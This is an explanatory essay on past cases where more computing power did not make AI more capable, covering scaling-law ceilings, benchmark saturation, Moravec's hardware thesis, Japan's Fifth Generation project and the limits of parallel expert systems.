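# When more computing power did not make AI more capable: past cases, their causes, and whether forecasts can see the next one

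## What does it mean for more compute to fail?

Computers have become faster and cheaper throughout the history of artificial intelligence (AI), and for most of that time AI programs have improved along with them. But there are exceptions. Programs for the board game Go hardly got stronger in the early 2000s, although processors kept getting faster. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules written by human specialists, gained little from the parallel machines that engineers built for them in the 1980s. Small neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights, gained little from longer training. The usual explanation is that these programs lacked something other than computing power. That is easy to assert afterwards but hard to check, because a flat line on a chart of progress can have several causes.

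### Terms

Compute is the number of operations used to train or run a program. Training fits a program's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to data. Running means using the trained program, as when a chess program searches through possible moves before each turn. For language models, which produce text, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute at roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that rule, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Compute can be short for training alone or for running alone, so it matters which of the two increased.

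Capability is measured performance on a stated task, such as a game rating or an error rate. A complement is an input that compute needs in order to be useful. Complements can include data, algorithms, training objectives (the quantities that training is meant to raise or lower) and, in game programs, evaluation functions (the rules that score positions the program does not search any further). The bottleneck at a given time is the complement whose shortage limits capability.

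A stall is a period in which compute rises but capability barely improves. A ceiling is the level that a method approaches but does not pass, however much compute it gets. Whether an improvement looks small depends on the scale used to measure it. A program that goes from 99% to 99.9% correct gains less than one percentage point but makes 90% fewer errors.

### Four causes of a flat line

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's large new model, Orion, had not performed as well as the company wanted. The economist Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib, took this as a sign of diminishing returns to more training data. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns had always diminished and that developers had fitted curves to forecast by how much. A shortfall would be news only if it exceeded the forecast, and the reports did not make clear what kind of shortfall this was. The training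 run might have failed. The model might have had only ten times the compute of its predecessor, when earlier generations had increased it by a factor of about a hundred. It might have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on benchmarks, or done better on benchmarks without users noticing.

The same sorting applies to older cases, where four causes need separating.

One possible explanation is that the compute never reached the researchers. Even when faster chips were on the market, a given laboratory may not have bought them, or its programs may not have been able to use them. The only way to tell is to count the operations the laboratory actually ran.

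Another is that returns diminished as expected. Each further multiplication of compute still helped, though by less in absolute terms than the one before, so this is not a stall. Where a scaling law exists (a fitted formula relating performance to compute, model size or amount of data), one can check for this by extending the curve and seeing whether the new result lies on it.

More compute can also fail to help when a complement, such as data, is missing. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a neural network that learns to predict the behaviour of a test system called Silverbox from recorded measurements. Beyond about 10¹² training operations, more compute barely lowered the error. The paper attributes this to the fixed number of real measurements. For simulated systems, the researchers had picked datasets large enough to avoid such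 flattening.

Lastly, the test may have stopped measuring improvement. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, was for a time the standard test of AI coding. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected working solutions or required features the problem text didn't mention.

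That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that solved everything else and could not guess the hidden requirements would have scored around 84%. Scores have since risen well past that, to a high of 97.00% as of September 1, 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which retires the test as saturated. But OpenAI had found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the problems or their official fixes from memory. Neither the slowdown nor the later rise is therefore good evidence about coding ability.

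*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it studied. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice, and stagnated if the scores are merely indistinguishable. However, its saturation index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest achievable score, so five models clustered at 40% can rate as highly as five clustered at 98%. The 29 may therefore include benchmarks on which models have stalled well below the test's limit.

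### How a missing input limits output

Economists have a compact way to describe inputs that need each other. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two equally weighted inputs the function is

output = (½C^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is compute, X is the other input, and ρ (rho) sets how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 output is the plain average of the two, and enough compute makes up for any lack of X. As ρ falls, replacement gets harder. Below zero the inputs are complements, and output has a ceiling if only one of them grows.

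Take ρ = −1. The formula then gives the harmonic mean, the same average that applies to speed on a journey in two equal halves. Someone who drives the first half at 30 km/h cannot average more than 60, however fast the second half goes. With X in the place of the slow half, the numbers are these:

| Compute C | Output with X = 1 | Output with X = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
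| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 3.99 |

With X = 1, the first tenfold increase in compute adds 0.82 to output, the next adds 0.16, and the one after that adds 0.02. Output never reaches 2. At C = 1,000, doubling compute again brings output to 1.999, while doubling X brings it to 3.99, almost twice what it was before.

In the top row, where the machine is slow (C = 1), the same doubling of X raises output by only a third. A new algorithm or a bigger dataset can look unimpressive when it first appears and become decisive once machines are fast, so an invention's effect may come long after the invention itself.

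A weak shortage is much harder to notice than a strong one. The ceiling for X = 1 is 2 at ρ = −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to the pace of AI research and calculates a ceiling of 32 at ρ = −0.2. At that value, a thousandfold increase in compute raises output from 1 to about 10, which is about a third of the ceiling, so someone watching output rise would have little reason to suspect that a ceiling exists.

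*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the inputs that limit total output "weak links". In its model of the economy, even if every task but one had unlimited output, the remaining task would still limit the total. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

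The formula is only an illustration, since nobody can measure an algorithm or a training objective in units of X, and a program's rating does not come in units of output. But the same pattern appears in measured data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an equation that relates a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the model's size and the amount of data. If model size grows without limit and the data stays fixed, the loss in their equation approaches a level that depends only on the data. That level is about 4.0 for 22 million tokens, about the smallest dataset they used, and about 2.1 for 23 billion tokens, about the largest. Kaplan and colleagues describe growing one input while holding the other fixed as entering "a regime of diminishing returns". In the sense defined above, this is the approach to a ceiling, which more data raises.

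### Power laws, and why a short record misleads

When neither data nor model size was the limit, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.050. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, about 11%. A loss of 100 becomes 89, then 79, then 71, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute. These returns are poor by most standards, but they shrink slowly. The third tenfold increase still brings about four fifths of the gain from the first, compared with about a fiftieth in the production function with ρ = −1.

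No real system can follow a pure power law for ever, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, therefore writes the law with a floor:

loss = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

The power law now applies only to the part of the loss above L∞. The production function behaves similarly. With ρ = −1 and X = 1, its distance from the ceiling is exactly 2/(C + 1), which approximates a power law when C is large. So a smooth power-law decline does not rule out a ceiling. It matters how high the floor L∞ is and whether it moves when some other input improves.

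A short stretch of data may not reveal whether an error curve has a floor. Suppose one invented curve is a pure power law, 100·C^(−0.05), and another has a floor at 50 and follows 50 + 50·C^(−0.115). Between C = 1 and C = 100, they differ by less than one point, which is smaller than the scatter in many experiments. At C = 1 million, the pure power law has fallen to 50 and the other curve to 60. At C = 1 trillion, they are at 25 and 52.

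Experiments run into the same difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four small model sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the error floor varied wildly, and the researchers judge such estimates unreliable until a curve begins to level off. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), a flat stretch may mean that a curve has levelled off, or that it has yet to reach the point where the error starts to drop sharply. In the second case, the model only needs more compute.

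### What evidence a missing complement needs

Showing that a complement was missing therefore requires evidence that compute rose while capability did not, and that capability rose soon after the complement arrived.

Showing that compute rose requires a count of the operations used by the programs in question, and they must be the relevant kind of operations. Adding training compute, for example, is a poor test of a program that needed more search at run time. Showing that capability did not rise requires a comparison with the gains from earlier increases in compute, or ordinary diminishing returns will be mistaken for a stall. The test must also leave room for higher scores, which it probably does if human experts still score far above the programs.

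The rise after the complement arrived distinguishes one missing part from the others that might be blamed, but it is usually the weakest piece of evidence. New methods tend to arrive along with new machines, more money and more people, which could also explain the rise. The word "soon" is also imprecise. If an idea can wait years for machines fast enough to make it useful, an advocate can pick whichever date suits the argument. Where the supposed complement has never arrived, the claim remains a conjecture. This is the case for Silverbox, where someone would have to take more measurements and see the error fall to confirm the claim.

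Spending statistics are a poor substitute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether compute and researchers' labour are complements in AI research, and got opposite answers from the same 27 observations under two reasonable versions of the model.

Running the old method on the new machine and the new method on the old one gives better evidence, because each test changes only one thing. If the complement was the bottleneck, the old method should gain little from the new machine. The new method may do only modestly better than the old one on the old machine, as in the top row of the table, and the large gain should appear when the new method runs on the new machine. Researchers often express the value of a better algorithm as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. But some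 improvements have no finite compute equivalent. In the table, doubling X at C = 1,000 raises output to 3.99, while with X = 1 output stays below 2 however much compute is added.

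## Did AI researchers before 1990 really have more compute?

Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI researchers got hardly any of that increase. In his account, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) in the early 1960s and still did in 1990. If he is right, AI fell far short of its founders' hopes in that period without having much extra compute to waste. He argued that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get faster machines, a thesis that Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, revived under the name "Compute Theory of Everything".

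### Cheaper machines instead of faster ones

Moravec's article and a chapter of his book from the same year, *Power and Presence* (1998), give typical machines, prices and speeds:

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | several million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | about $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
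| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | about $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | personal computer | a few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | personal computer | a few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

Before 1990, each time computing became ten times cheaper, AI laboratories bought machines at about a tenth of the price, so their computing power stayed about the same. In the early 1960s the United States government paid for large computers because it feared another surprise like Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Military research funding shrank at the end of the Vietnam war, and AI groups spent the 1970s on ageing equipment. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it. Laboratories stopped moving to cheaper machines around 1990, when a 1 MIPS machine cost so little that nobody needed a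 cheaper one. From then on, hardware improvements gave them faster machines instead, and the power available to an AI program doubled every year.

According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), nuclear weapons laboratories used the same class of machine as AI researchers in the early 1960s, but then bought one new supercomputer after another. AI researchers did not have that much compute.

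Moravec had a case to make, so an account from the time is a useful check. *Computing Facilities*, by the computer scientist Scott Fahlman (1980), advised new AI laboratories on what to buy. It reported that the vast majority of AI researchers used either the VAX or machines of the PDP-10 family (the DECsystem-20 and its predecessor). Fahlman expected personal machines to replace these and to be at least comparable in speed to the KA-10, the original PDP-10 processor, which he called the workhorse of "an earlier era". He therefore expected the best equipment of the 1980s to give each researcher roughly the computing power that a whole laboratory had shared a decade before.

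That last point complicates Moravec's flat line. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), his first statement of the argument, Moravec estimated that each user of a shared PDP-10 got about a tenth of its power. Someone who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a private Sun-3 therefore got perhaps ten times as much computing power, although the new machine was hardly faster. Processors also improved a little. By November 1976 the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Facilities* (1976) listed a KL10, a newer model that one of Moravec's colleagues estimated was five times as fast as the KA-10. MIPS is also a crude unit, since an instruction may do more work on one machine than on another. "Frozen" is therefore too strong a word, but a gain of ten or even fifty times is still tiny compared with a factor of a hundred thousand.

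Fahlman also complained about a shortage of addressable memory, which MIPS does not measure. Programs on the DECsystem-20 could directly address only about 262,000 words, a limit inherited from the PDP-6 that a faster processor would not have removed. He thought this limit had "seriously impeded the recent progress of AI", because AI programs had to hold a lot of knowledge.

### The exception: chess

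Computer chess did get powerful hardware, because a winning machine was good advertising. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs at various times, and the best programs ran on supercomputers or on circuits built for the game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 256 special chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec estimated that an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, which makes Deep Blue equivalent to a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, though only at chess. That is about 6,000 times the computing power he gives for a typical AI program in 1998.

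The ratings of chess programs rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997. Chess was the one prominent branch of AI whose compute grew without a break, and it improved, as Moravec's thesis predicts. He wrote that petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering also had access to the largest computers, but their results were mostly secret.

Chess is a favourable case, however, because its programs already had a method, search, that could turn more speed into better play. Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Progress in chess does not show whether a program for understanding stories would have improved on the same machine.

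### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI advanced. If it was the typical researcher's machine, the field could have made much faster progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the largest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed figures for that maximum between 1960 and 1990, not a table of typical machines. Hanson thought that before 1990 some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors working in parallel.

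Moravec replied that all the money spent on AI computers over decades would not have bought and maintained one serious supercomputer. A handful of AI laboratories received CM-2 Connection Machines, with 4,096 processors each, but these got little use. He had tried one himself in 1992, with a program that combined a robot's sensor readings into a map. After half a dozen attempts at rewriting the program, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 from the ordinary workstation on his desk, because the processors spent so long passing data to one another.

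This answer is good for the CM-2 but only partial for the thirty years. The comparison dates from 1992, when workstations had become much faster. The same 40 MIPS would have been forty times the speed of a late-1980s Sun-3. Moravec also mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over holidays, which was a great deal of compute for someone whose own machine was modest. He never supplied the year-by-year maximum that Hanson had asked for.

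Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made each of them a hundred times more powerful, a lead of about seven years with power doubling yearly. But he added that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that 1% of the researchers with 10% of the money would still have had ten times as much each, so by Moravec's own reasoning pooling was still worthwhile. Moravec then conceded that ten researchers with supercomputers could not do enough trial and error, and that if someone handed a few people a vast amount of compute overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He now claimed only that compute set the pace of progress given the people and money AI actually had. Hanson replied that to go further they would need a production function relating successful experiments to both researchers and MIPS.

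Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Moravec saw progress follow hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing speed. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge someone would have to write down. Moravec answered that human intuition requires trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". That concedes the point, because it makes knowledge a second missing input, which faster processors do not supply.

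### A test that needed only patience

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had raised a similar doubt at Stanford 22 years earlier. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. He accepted that the shortest route could still include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

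McCarthy also proposed a way to test whether computer vision lacked only speed. Moravec had estimated that human vision applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image, and that a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million points. Fully processing one image would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the new KL10 would cut that to about nine. If speed was the only obstacle, McCarthy argued, somebody ought to be able to demonstrate human-like vision on a single picture by letting the machine run overnight.

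This argument is logically sound, and running the program for longer is the easiest way to test for a compute shortage. In practice, the test was less fair. A single image nearly filled the memory of such a machine. Nobody gets a vision program right on the first attempt either, and a thousand trial runs at nine hours each would have occupied the KL10 for about a year. Slow machines hold back research mainly by leaving no time to try some experiments, so a shortage of compute can itself be why a good algorithm is missing.

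### Why the training records look different

Two later studies seem to contradict Moravec. In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues added older systems to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a study of the compute used in training. They found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and that AI's booms and busts were barely visible in the trend. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of about 120,000 in thirty years, which is as much as the general growth in computer power that, according to Moravec, did not reach AI.

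Part of the answer is that Moravec's figure is a speed, while the figures in these studies are the total number of operations in a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasts and how many machines share it. A 1 MIPS computer executes 60 million instructions in a minute and 600 billion in a week, so a researcher who runs it for a week uses about 10,000 times as much compute as one who runs it for a minute.

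The studies also cover different programs. Sevilla and colleagues included only learning systems that advanced the state of the art and were notable, for instance because they were heavily cited or historically important. OpenAI looked for well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time". Fahlman described AI programming in 1980 as mostly symbol manipulation. The typical AI program of the 1970s could not have qualified for either study, because a program that follows hand-written rules has no training run to count.

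Finally, the early data are sparse. Sevilla and colleagues had 19 systems for 58 years, and Sastry and colleagues had about ten for the years before 2012, estimated to within a factor of ten or so. A trend fitted to so few points can hide a long pause, and there appears to have been one. In Sevilla and colleagues' list of systems that set a new record for training compute, Pandemonium (1959) comes directly before NetTalk (1987). Pandemonium was a pattern-recognition program, listed for its work on Morse code, and NetTalk was a neural network that learned to pronounce English. For the 28 years between them, no learning system in the dataset used more compute than Pandemonium had. The steady doubling trend connects a cluster of systems from around 1960 to another that begins in the late 1980s, and between those clusters the data agree quite well with Moravec.

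According to the research organisation Epoch AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. Before 1990, by contrast, the money available for each machine was falling, which cancelled most of the gains from better hardware.

### Which failures were shortages of compute?

Most AI programs before 1990 gained little compute over the years, and some fields clearly had too little, so the broad claim that AI wasted thirty years of growing compute is wrong. Moravec recalled that mobile robots of the 1980s could not reliably cross a room, while those of the late 1990s drove across the country. Even mathematical reasoning, where researchers had felt the shortage least, sometimes needed more compute than the old machines had. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.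 The run took five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

Compute may not have been the only thing missing. In 1992, Moravec's group found ways to cut the computation needed to build three-dimensional maps for robots by a factor of 100. Between then and 2000, the computers he describes went from 20 MIPS to 1,000, a factor of 50, so better algorithms contributed at least as much to that task as better hardware. Speech recognition gained data at the same time as speed. Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon system from 1992, had over 100 MIPS available, but it was also trained on hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

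The record before 1990 shows little about whether more compute would have improved programs built on hand-written knowledge, because hardly anyone tried giving them much more. The main exception is the parallel inference hardware of the 1980s, including Japan's Fifth Generation machines, which was built to make such programs faster. Neural networks after 1987 are a better candidate for a real stall, because their training compute had begun to set records again. Go is the clearest case. Its progress was slow in the early 2000s, even though an ordinary personal computer already had several hundred times the power of the machines AI researchers had used for the previous thirty years.

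## Why did faster inference machines not make expert systems smarter?

In the 1980s, when most AI researchers used computers that ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), Japan and the United States paid for computers designed to run AI programs quickly. The best-known effort, Japan's Fifth Generation project, ended with machines about a thousand times as fast at logical inference as an ordinary workstation, but it did not produce the computers that could converse and learn, which its planners had described in 1981. Much of the reason is how rule-based programs work.

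### Match, choose, fire

An expert system keeps facts about the current case in a working memory, and knowledge about its field in if-then rules. Suppose three rules advise the owner of a car that will not start:

1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat, then advise charging it.
3. If the engine does not turn, then advise replacing the starter motor.

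The owner enters two facts: the engine does not turn, and the headlights are dim. The program compares these facts with the conditions of every rule and finds that rules 1 and 3 apply. It has to choose one, and this program picks the rule with more conditions, which is rule 1. Firing it adds "the battery is flat" to the program's memory, and the cycle starts again. Now rules 2 and 3 apply. They have one condition each, so the program breaks the tie by picking the rule that matches the newest fact, which is rule 2. It fires rule 2, advises charging the battery and stops.

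Rules in real systems are harder to match because they contain variables. *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor* (Gupta, Tambe and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of a rule that looks for a block of the colour named in the current goal. To match this rule, the program has to compare pairs of facts. In OPS5, a widely used rule language, matching took about 90% of the running time.

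A computer a thousand times faster would apply the same rules and reach the same result sooner. If the real fault is a corroded cable, the program would still advise the car owner to charge the battery, because no rule mentions cables. If the car is out of fuel, the engine turns, no rule applies, and the program would still stop without giving any advice.

But speed does matter when an answer has a deadline. Lau and Yan (1991), in *Parallel Processing and Expert Systems*, a survey for NASA, cite an estimate that a self-driving vehicle would need about a trillion operations per second to see well enough for the long-range goals of Strategic Computing, a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The best machines performed about 100 million. Compute at run time really was too scarce here, but the task was vision, which requires processing a stream of images.

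Speed also helps when the rules already contain the answer and the program has to search for it. A theorem follows from the axioms whether or not anyone has found the proof, so a faster theorem prover can prove more. A faster medical program may still miss the diagnosis, because its rules may leave out the patient's disease.

### The Fifth Generation project

The Japanese planners knew that intelligent computers would need knowledge as well as speed. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), written for the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, described computers for the 1990s that would accept speech and images, converse in everyday language, learn, and draw inferences. According to the report, these abilities depended on great improvements in processing speed and memory, but a computer that accepts speech would also need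 enough knowledge to understand it.

The engineering goal was narrower. The project aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), according to an overview by the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa, who helped plan it. The overview is reproduced in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. One logical inference is roughly one step in which the program matches a goal against a rule. A typical workstation of the time ran at about 100,000 LIPS, according to the encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*, so the prototype was meant to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

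The Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The ministry set up a central institute, ICOT, and staffed it mainly with engineers on loan from computer manufacturers. ICOT's first machine, which had a single processor, ran at about 30,000 LIPS. For its parallel machines in 1992, *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (Tärnlund) gives a speed of about 100 million LIPS, and *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives 150 million. Either figure meets the lower end of the target.

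Tärnlund added that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". He did not explain why, but the project had changed its programming language. It began with Prolog, in which a program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. Prolog had no built-in way to run steps at the same time, so ICOT designed a new language, KL1, in which a program commits to one rule and does not go back. A KL1 inference therefore leaves out some of the work of a Prolog inference.

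The change, made in pursuit of parallel speed, also set back work on applications. Much of ICOT's early research on natural language used Prolog. Haridi and Sundstrom reported in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that the project could not make effective use of this research after the change. ICOT had tried to translate Prolog's methods into KL1, with only partial success.

When the project showed a 16-processor machine in the United States in 1989, its leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they originally expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut*. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, said its main aim was now parallel processing and the programming that went with it, rather than language comprehension.

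### What the evaluators found

ICOT invited foreign researchers to assess its results in June 1992, and most of them liked the approach. Shapiro (1992), who had designed one of the languages that inspired KL1, joked that the workshop's speakers were the "Logic Programming Mafia", there to persuade ministry officials to keep the institute open. He judged that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications showed only that the approach was practical, not that it was clearly superior. ICOT had built the applications in an artificial setting, and he thought the people who needed them should have developed them instead.

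Gallaire wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he found few applications to real problems, though he had expected to see some of the technology in use by the end of the project. He thought the parallel theorem provers went beyond the state of the art, but warned that parallelism could not solve every difficult problem. He also wrote that speed was "probably not the only answer" when discussing the project's work on solving systems of constraints.

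Bibel (1992) gave the most favourable review. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, he called the project an outstanding success but admitted that he might be biased. Some of the project's programs had sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, yet he put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". Feigenbaum and Shrobe reported that the applications existed only as demonstrations nobody had deployed.

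Since these reviewers sympathised with the project, their doubts about its applications carry more weight than their praise for its machines. But their reports are weak evidence of a stall in the sense used here, because Shapiro, Gallaire and Bibel give no error rate or other score for the same application on slow and fast machines. The timing was also unfavourable, since the parallel machines came late in the project. Bibel wrote that ICOT had produced all its KL1 software in about two and a half years. Few outsiders could use that software, because it ran only on ICOT's own hardware.

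Japan's project met its speed target but did not deliver the abilities in its plan. It had largely stopped pursuing some of those abilities before its fastest machines existed, so the popular story that Japan built fast machines and then found they could not think is overstated. Evidence that a lack of speed was not what held back rule-based programs has to come from the programs themselves.

### Why a thousand processors did not help much

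At Carnegie Mellon University, Anoop Gupta, Charles Forgy, Allen Newell and Robert Wedig studied how much faster OPS5 programs could run on parallel hardware. They concluded in 1986 that the gain would be only about tenfold, however many processors a machine had. They gave three reasons:

- Each change to working memory affects few rules.
- Those rules need very different amounts of work.
- The program makes few changes before it has to stop and choose again.

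The number of affected rules averaged about 35 and did not grow with the size of the program. *Parallel Processing and Expert Systems*, a survey by Yan and Lau of NASA, explains why. An expert system covers many situations, but only a small part of its knowledge bears on any one of them. Programmers also divide large problems into pieces they can think about, and the size of those pieces depends on the programmer, not the problem.

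Many processors then sit idle because some rules take longer to process than others. Suppose a change affects 35 rules, of which 34 take one unit of time each and one takes ten. A single processor needs 44 units. Thirty-five processors still need ten, because 34 of them finish early and wait for the last, so the work is done only 4.4 times faster. The program can't choose which rule to fire until all 35 are done, because the slowest may be the right one.

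Gupta also objected to building machines from very many processors, because each processor then had to be weak. In the prototype of DADO, a machine Columbia University designed for rule-based programs, each processor had only 8 kilobytes of memory and took two microseconds per instruction.

Gupta and colleagues later tested these limits on a real computer, an Encore Multimax with 16 processors of about 0.75 MIPS each. They first rewrote the standard OPS5 system from Lisp into C, a faster language, and improved how it stored partial matches. Then they split the matching among 13 processes.

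| Program | Rules | Gain from rewriting, on one processor | Gain in matching from 13 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver, which lays out wiring on chips | 637 | 12.9 times | 8.2 times |
| Rubik, which solves Rubik's cube | 70 | 12.1 times | 11.4 times |
| Tourney, which schedules tournaments | 17 | 24.6 times | 2.4 times |

After further tuning, the largest parallel speedup for any of the programs was 12.4 times. The researchers used a different computer to measure the speedup from rewriting the software, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Still, all three programs gained more from better software on one processor than from the extra processors. Gupta and colleagues warned that other groups had reported large parallel gains by comparing their new systems with the slow Lisp version.

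An experiment at the research company BBN seemed to contradict this. *Parallelism in the Execution of a Routine Knowledge Rule System* (Boulanger, 1986) describes running a program with 221 rules on a Butterfly computer with 16 processors. The rules were in 51 packets, one for each item of information about the case. The program took 50.5 seconds on one processor and 14.2 seconds with the packets running in parallel. Nearly all of the 14.2 seconds went on one packet of 25 rules, so Boulanger also split up the larger packets. This cut the time to 6.4 seconds, almost eight times faster than on one processor. With a second set of data, the speedup was 8.3 times.

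An eightfold gain is no larger than those at Carnegie Mellon. The disagreement was about what would happen with more processors. Boulanger saw no barrier to running programs of this type on many processors, if someone wrote large enough ones, because the BBN rules were completely independent. No rule had to wait for another's conclusion, so the computer could check them all at once. In OPS5 programs, as in the car example, one rule often supplies a fact that another needs.

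The two groups' systems also did different amounts of unnecessary work. OPS5 used an algorithm called Rete, which remembers earlier matches and rechecks only those that a new fact affects. The BBN program ran all 221 rules, of which only six fired on the first set of data and 15 on the second. Boulanger recognised that Rete had removed some of the potential parallelism by making most of the matching unnecessary. Some of the apparent benefit of parallel hardware therefore came from speeding up work that could have been avoided.

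Boulanger also conceded that independent rules are much less powerful than OPS5. Such rules suit routine classification, where an expert can settle each item separately, but they cannot support a long argument that depends on intermediate conclusions.

Both results concern running time, and neither group claimed that its programs reached better conclusions. In the Carnegie Mellon measurements, each change affected about 35 rules in small and large programs alike, so adding thousands of rules need not make a program much slower. Developers could have added far more knowledge without a faster machine, provided somebody could write it.

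### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The hard part of building an expert system was getting an expert's knowledge into the program, which Bennett and Engelmore called a "crucial bottleneck" in *Experience Using EMYCIN*. Usually a programmer, or "knowledge engineer", interviewed an expert, wrote rules, ran them on cases and asked the expert what had gone wrong. Building a set of rules by hand could take several person-years, according to Davis in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*.

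Expert systems could produce excellent results within a narrow field. Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) described systems that had reached expert level in scientific and medical inference. One well-known system, MYCIN, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, it worked well when its rules were complete and correct, but the rules were difficult to set up, and it was hard to find which rule had caused a mistake.

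Such a program could fail without warning outside its field, a weakness researchers called brittleness. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that programs like MYCIN focused on a single task and mostly used ready-made tactics rather than reasoning from first principles. Their rules often did not specify when they stopped being valid. The rule about dim headlights works for most cars that will not start, but it does not include the fact that a bad cable causes the same symptoms.

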